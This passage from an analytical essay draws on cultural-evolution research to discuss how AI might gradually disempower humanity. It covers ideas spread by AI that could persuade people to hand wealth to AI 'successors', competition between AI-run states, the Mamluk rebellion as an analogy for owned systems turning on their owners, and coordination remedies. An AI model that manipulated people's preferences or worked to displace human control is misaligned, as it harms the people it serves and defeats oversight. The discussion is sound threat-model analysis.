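*AI isn't coming for your job, it's coming for your mind* (2026), an article from the investment firm Baillie Gifford, cites Muthukrishna's argument in *A Theory of Everyone* that humanity has learned at three speeds. Genetic evolution takes hundreds or thousands of generations, cultural evolution takes hundreds or thousands of years, and individuals learn by trial and error within a lifetime. AI is a fourth system, which searches the whole record of human culture for patterns that neither a culture nor a person would find.

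The article's example is AlphaGo, which trained on human games before it played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat it without training on any human games. So a machine sometimes doesn't need the human record, at least where fixed rules decide who has won.

Muthukrishna's talk at the Berkeley workshop was to be about cultural evolution and alignment (getting AI to act as people intend). In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers ask where AI's values will come from and what happens when humans "aren't the only source of ideas".

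Patel argued that AI could form a far larger collective brain than people can. An AI system can copy everything it knows instead of teaching it, and the number of copies can keep growing. He said humans would be like the isolated Tasmanians next to such a population. Henrich told Patel that he had no strong opinions about how far AI might go.

Henrich agreed that AI could greatly expand the collective brain but worried that it might lack some of what makes people inventive. People meet by chance, and in Silicon Valley, companies cite one another's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. People also make copying mistakes, some of which are improvements, and wars and epidemics force them to try new things. Henrich would rather use AI to help groups of people solve problems, because people have "stuff they care about" and want to invent.

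His own model of skill shows how much copying mistakes could matter. For the harder skill in the earlier example, α (learners' typical shortfall from the best maker) was 9 and β (the variation in their results) was 1. The table compares 5,000 people learning that skill with 5,000 imagined AI systems that copy more accurately.

| Learners | α | β | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 1 | +0.1 |
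| AI systems that vary as much as people | 1 | 1 | +8.1 |
| AI systems that vary much less | 1 | 1/9 | +0.01 |
| Perfect copies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accurate copying speeds up progress enormously if AI systems keep trying different things. It adds almost nothing if they all do the same thing, because a million identical copies are no better than one at finding a new method, though they can apply an existing one many more times.

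Engineers can add variety deliberately, and Henrich accepted that running many different versions might solve the problem. A lack of variety hasn't stopped AI from producing new mathematics where a computer can check the results. The problem may be harder for institutions, whose effects can take centuries to appear. Henrich thinks one branch of Christianity transformed European societies by breaking up large kin groups into small families, and he isn't sure an AI would have thought of that.

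### Ideas that don't need people

*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) considers which ideas would spread if AI systems passed them on. People have always had to remember recipes and survive making them, which limits how long or dangerous a cake recipe can be. AI loosens both limits. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, an idea taken from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue.

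Kulveit's title refers to a disaster in southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman called Nongqawuse prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. Nobody believes the prophecy now, because it ruined the community that believed it.

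Similarly, a germ that kills its hosts too quickly has little chance to spread, unless it spreads mainly through another species. Kulveit thinks ideas that harm people could spread through AI in the same way.

An invented example shows the difference. For a belief that only people hold:

new believers per believer = people converted each year × years the believer survives

A believer who converts one person every two years and lives another 20 years makes ten converts. If the belief kills believers within a year, each makes half a convert on average, and the belief dies out. But if AI systems also hold the belief, and each passes it to ten others, it keeps spreading whatever happens to the people who act on it.

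Readers of the essay raised good objections. One said the argument proves too much, because most of the world's ideas already spread without Xhosa brains, yet they haven't evolved to destroy the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. Another asked why an idea that doesn't need people would harm them rather than have no effect on them.

Indifference can still do a lot of damage. The Xhosa had been losing land for decades to British settlers, whose beliefs about who was entitled to it could spread without Xhosa approval. The lung disease that was killing Xhosa cattle had also come from Europe, and the colonial governor used the famine to take more land. This history also makes the prophecy a poor example of what a harmful idea does by itself.

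Kulveit thinks the ideas most likely to spread are those that persuade people to use their resources to promote them, such as the idea that AI systems are people's rightful successors and should inherit their wealth. He doesn't expect AI to talk people into mass suicide. People are worth persuading because they currently own nearly everything, which answers the question about indifference.

A reader replied that people would still have protection even if their work became worthless, because they could live on dividends and welfare payments, the police would arrest anyone who attacked them, and they could vote out a government that let them starve. Kulveit answers that economic and political power don't help people whose preferences someone else has hijacked. He writes that the Xhosa, for example, would have voted to kill their cattle if they had held a vote.

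That answer depends on whether AI can make large numbers of people want things that are against their interests, and there is little evidence on this yet. One supposed example of AI culture was partly human. It appeared on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), which opened in January 2026 and soon had manifestos and cult leaders. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), the researcher Ning Li found that people seeking attention had created many of these.

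### A joint society

Some researchers at Google are more hopeful. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model, and that people would live and work within the same networks. The essay is one of the first from the DeepMind Institute, a new forum for researchers inside and outside the company (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*).

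*Agent networks* (Neely, 2026) quotes the essay's claim that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", a temporary combination of models, memories and tools. A network of agents would be a collective brain with software in place of some of the people, and much of its intelligence would lie in its rules and procedures.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) set out the idea at greater length a few months earlier in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, which shares two authors with the essay. They use the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the whole economy. They expect future institutions to work like a courtroom, where the roles of judge and attorney stay the same whoever fills them. Government and company AI systems would check each other, and humans would "remain in the loop".

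But the courtroom comparison also weakens Evans and colleagues' argument. If an institution requires only that whoever fills a role can do the job, it has no reason to keep a human judge once an AI judge is better and cheaper. People would stay involved only if a law or a strong preference kept them there. The checks on concentrated power that Evans and colleagues propose would not by themselves prevent a society in which AI systems check one another and people do very little.

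James Evans also co-wrote *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which takes a more modest view of the technology. It compares large models with markets and state bureaucracies, which also gather information from many people and reorganise it. This comparison counts against treating today's models as a rival people, like the farmers who displaced foragers. It is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because people can lose control of decisions to markets and bureaucracies even though these have no minds of their own.

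### What parts lose when a whole forms

Evans and colleagues compare AI with the major transitions of evolution, in which formerly independent units became parts of a larger unit. Single cells, for example, became parts of animals. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described three features of such transitions, which Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* lists in arguing that AI is the next one:

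1. Units that could once reproduce independently can now reproduce only as part of the whole.
2. The units divide the work among themselves.
3. New ways of storing and passing on information develop.

Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, looks for what makes them possible and proposes five conditions:

1. **Reproduction.** A whole can produce others like itself, from one parent or several.
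2. **Fission and fusion.** A whole can split into parts, and separate units can join to form a new whole.
3. **Differential fitness.** Some variants leave more offspring than others.
4. **Cooperation.** Some mechanism makes the parts give up some of their own reproductive success for the whole.
5. **Heritable variation.** Offspring can inherit differences, including differences in how their parts join and cooperate.

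Turney finds that these conditions can account for seven transitions in biology, seven in human culture, and the origin of language. But all fifteen are transitions that happened, and the conditions are meant to show what is possible, not what is likely. Ordinary companies arguably meet them already, since they merge and split, copy successful rivals, and use contracts to make employees cooperate. So even if companies that use AI meet all five conditions, that is little evidence about whether humans and AI will become a single unit.

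The conditions are more useful for seeing what the parts lose when they join a larger organism. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Some of their genes have moved into the host cell's main genome, so mitochondria can no longer survive outside the cell. An animal's body also limits when its cells can multiply. Cells that escape these limits can become cancerous, and the immune system destroys many of them.

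Turney also describes a case in which the older partner disappeared. The earliest cells probably stored their genes in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. According to one hypothesis, a DNA virus infected such a cell and at first depended on it to reproduce. Over many generations, the virus's DNA took over the work of the cell's RNA genes, which became redundant and were lost. This may never have happened, but it is closer to gradual disempowerment than the story of mitochondria is, because cells still need their mitochondria and so have to maintain them.

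Biologists don't fully understand even the best-known transitions. *Our Eukaryotic Moment* (Rao, 2026) explains that the ancestors of complex cells may have acquired mitochondria early, which then helped them become complex, or may have been fairly complex before they acquired them. Because nobody knows which happened first, this history is not a reliable basis for predicting the order of events with AI.

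Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue that cultural inheritance is already driving a major evolutionary transition in humans. Culture can solve a problem long before genes adapt. Caesareans, for instance, save mothers and babies who would once have died. Hospitals and the knowledge behind them belong to groups, so a person's survival depends more and more on the group's culture and less on their own genes. If this continues, groups could replace individuals as the main units of human evolution.

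However, people still have their own children and can move from one society to another. The table shows how far they are from being parts of a society in the biological sense.

| | Mitochondrion | Worker ant | Person in a modern country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it reproduce? | Only inside the cell | Usually not | Yes |
| Can it survive alone? | No | Not for long | Rarely |
| Can it join another whole? | Almost never | Rarely | Often, if another country admits it |
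| Does the whole need such parts? | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far |

Waring and Wood could reply that the transition is unfinished, and that someone who emigrates only exchanges one society for another. Humanity as a whole can't go back to foraging. But being able to leave still gives people power. About three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and it built the wall because it needed those who remained. A state that didn't need workers could let them all leave, so threatening to leave would gain them nothing.

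### AI may not need human brains

All earlier collective brains consisted of human brains, so rulers and employers always needed people. Being needed protected people, and they would lose that protection if AI and robots could do everything that people do. This is the difference between AI and its precedents that most worsens the AI case.

The best reply is that people might not need to be useful if supporting them costs little. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* describes two imaginary countries run by AI. One devotes itself to its people's every need, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger and might eventually take over the first. But if supporting people costs little, the second country gains only a small advantage by spending less on them.

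Suppose people's consumption takes up 60% of the generous country's output. The same standard of living would take up 6% if AI increased output tenfold, and 0.6% if AI increased it a hundredfold. A rival that let its people starve would then gain very little. This argument holds only if people's demands grow much more slowly than the economy, and if the land and energy they use don't become too valuable for other purposes.

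Even a small disadvantage may matter if competition is fierce enough. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes a talk by Joe Carlsmith, who asked whether anyone can compete with "locusts" that use all their resources to replicate as fast as possible. In another talk, Morgan MacInnes argued that competitive pressure has sometimes forced states to treat their own citizens worse.

Scientific American also suggests that people could survive in a niche of their own, as bacteria did after animals evolved. Machines don't need oxygen or food, so they might leave the Earth to us. In the competition model from the Neanderthal example, if each AI system took a hundredth as much of what people need as another person would, people could survive alongside at most 100 AI systems for every person the Earth can support. Evans and colleagues expect trillions of agents beside eight billion people,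 and even one trillion would be 125 for each person. Many agents may use far less than a hundredth of a person's share, but a small effect per agent doesn't protect people if the number of agents has no limit.

If AI didn't need people and competition didn't force it to remove them, people's position would depend on goodwill, as King's did at Cooper Creek. Richard Ngo told the same workshop that future beings will differ greatly in power, and that we should aim for healthy unequal relationships like the one between parent and child. But most children grow up to be their parents' equals. Parents have also evolved to care about their children, whereas AI would have to get its concern for people from those who build it.

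### AI has designers and owners

Humans are in a better position with AI than foragers were with farmers or Neanderthals were with modern humans. People can train an AI system, test it before they use it and switch it off if it misbehaves, whereas foragers had no say in what farmers wanted and Neanderthals couldn't train modern humans to treat them well. AI also learns from human writing, so it starts with much more knowledge of human values than most conquerors had of the people they met.

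Farmers designed and owned their crops, much as companies design and own AI systems. They chose which seeds to plant and bred wheat that was easier to harvest, but still came to depend on it so heavily that they couldn't go back. They could control each plant, but not how farming changed their society. Similarly, a company may be able to switch off any one of its AI systems, but not all of them without going bankrupt.

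Designing each system well may also not be enough when many of them interact. Vallinder, in *Cultural Evolution and Cooperation in AI Agents*, warns that agents that learn from one another may undergo their own cultural evolution, with unexpected results. Even a thoroughly tested agent could pick up different habits from other companies' agents after its release. Neely proposes making a named person responsible for the whole system, including how its parts work together. That would help assign blame, but the person might not be able to predict what the system will do.

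Ownership also mainly protects the owners. According to Scientific American, they will profit from AI while people without a share become unemployed and poor. Even owners can lose control of what they own. The sultans of medieval Egypt relied on the Mamluks, whom they had bought as boys and trained to be their best soldiers. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took over the country. They had ambitions of their own, which AI might not have, but they rebelled even though the sultans had bought and trained them to be loyal.

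### Years instead of millennia

Farming took thousands of years to spread, whereas AI could change society within decades. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) says we can't rule out that AI progress will keep accelerating after AI reaches human level. It suggests that people might face a series of transformative changes instead of a single one.

Institutions would struggle if major changes came faster than they could adapt. If a country needs 15 years to adapt its schools, taxes and laws to a major change, and a new one comes every five years, it will always be adapting to three at once. Early farmers had much longer, yet average height in parts of Europe still took about 6,000 years to recover after the shift to farming. Genetic change is also far too slow for human biology to adapt in time.

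Speed could also help people, because they notice sudden changes more easily than slow ones. If the human share of economic decisions fell from 90% to 10% over 2,000 years, it would fall by one percentage point per generation, and nobody would remember a time when it was much higher. If the same fall took 20 years, the share would drop by four points a year. Most adults would remember how things used to work, and many would still have their old skills, so going back would be easier.

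However, Henrich told Patel that when culture changes faster, people do better to learn from younger people, because older people's skills are out of date. The young might therefore pay less attention to those who remember having more control. On balance, speed probably makes the AI case worse, because people would have to notice the problem, agree on a response and carry it out before they lost the means to do so.

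### People can see it coming

Early farmers could not have known what farming would lead to. Today, researchers are discussing the loss of human control to AI while people still run governments and companies. This is the clearest advantage over the historical cases, if people can act together on what they know.

Duvenaud has discussed with a critic why national leaders and heads of companies might fail to coordinate even after they realised what was happening. He agrees that truthful AI advisers might be enough to prevent this, but asks why leaders today so often appoint or listen to bad advisers. Good advice also doesn't remove conflicts of interest between leaders. The two villages that wanted to give up farming each knew what was best for both, but neither could safely go first.

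Countries have sometimes solved problems like this. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and nearly all of them complied. Only a few companies made most of these chemicals, and they could develop substitutes at a reasonable cost. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, too, which should make them easier to monitor. But a country that held back on AI might give up much more wealth and military power than countries did by phasing out those chemicals. In that respect AI is closer to climate change, which Scientific American cites as a failure of foresight and coordination.

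It is also unclear what countries should agree to. Scientific American argues that early choices matter most, because the animals that happened to survive half a billion years ago determined much of what lives today. Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, recommends caution about fixing values too early and favours a society open to variation and competition. Competition between groups helped produce large-scale cooperation among people, so ending it completely could also stop useful change. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people aside.

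Countries could allow competition while banning particular ways of winning, as they do with laws against child labour. They could, for example, require human approval for certain decisions and review the rule every few years. Such a rule would be easiest to pass while the economy still depends on human work, because workers can then strike if their government refuses.
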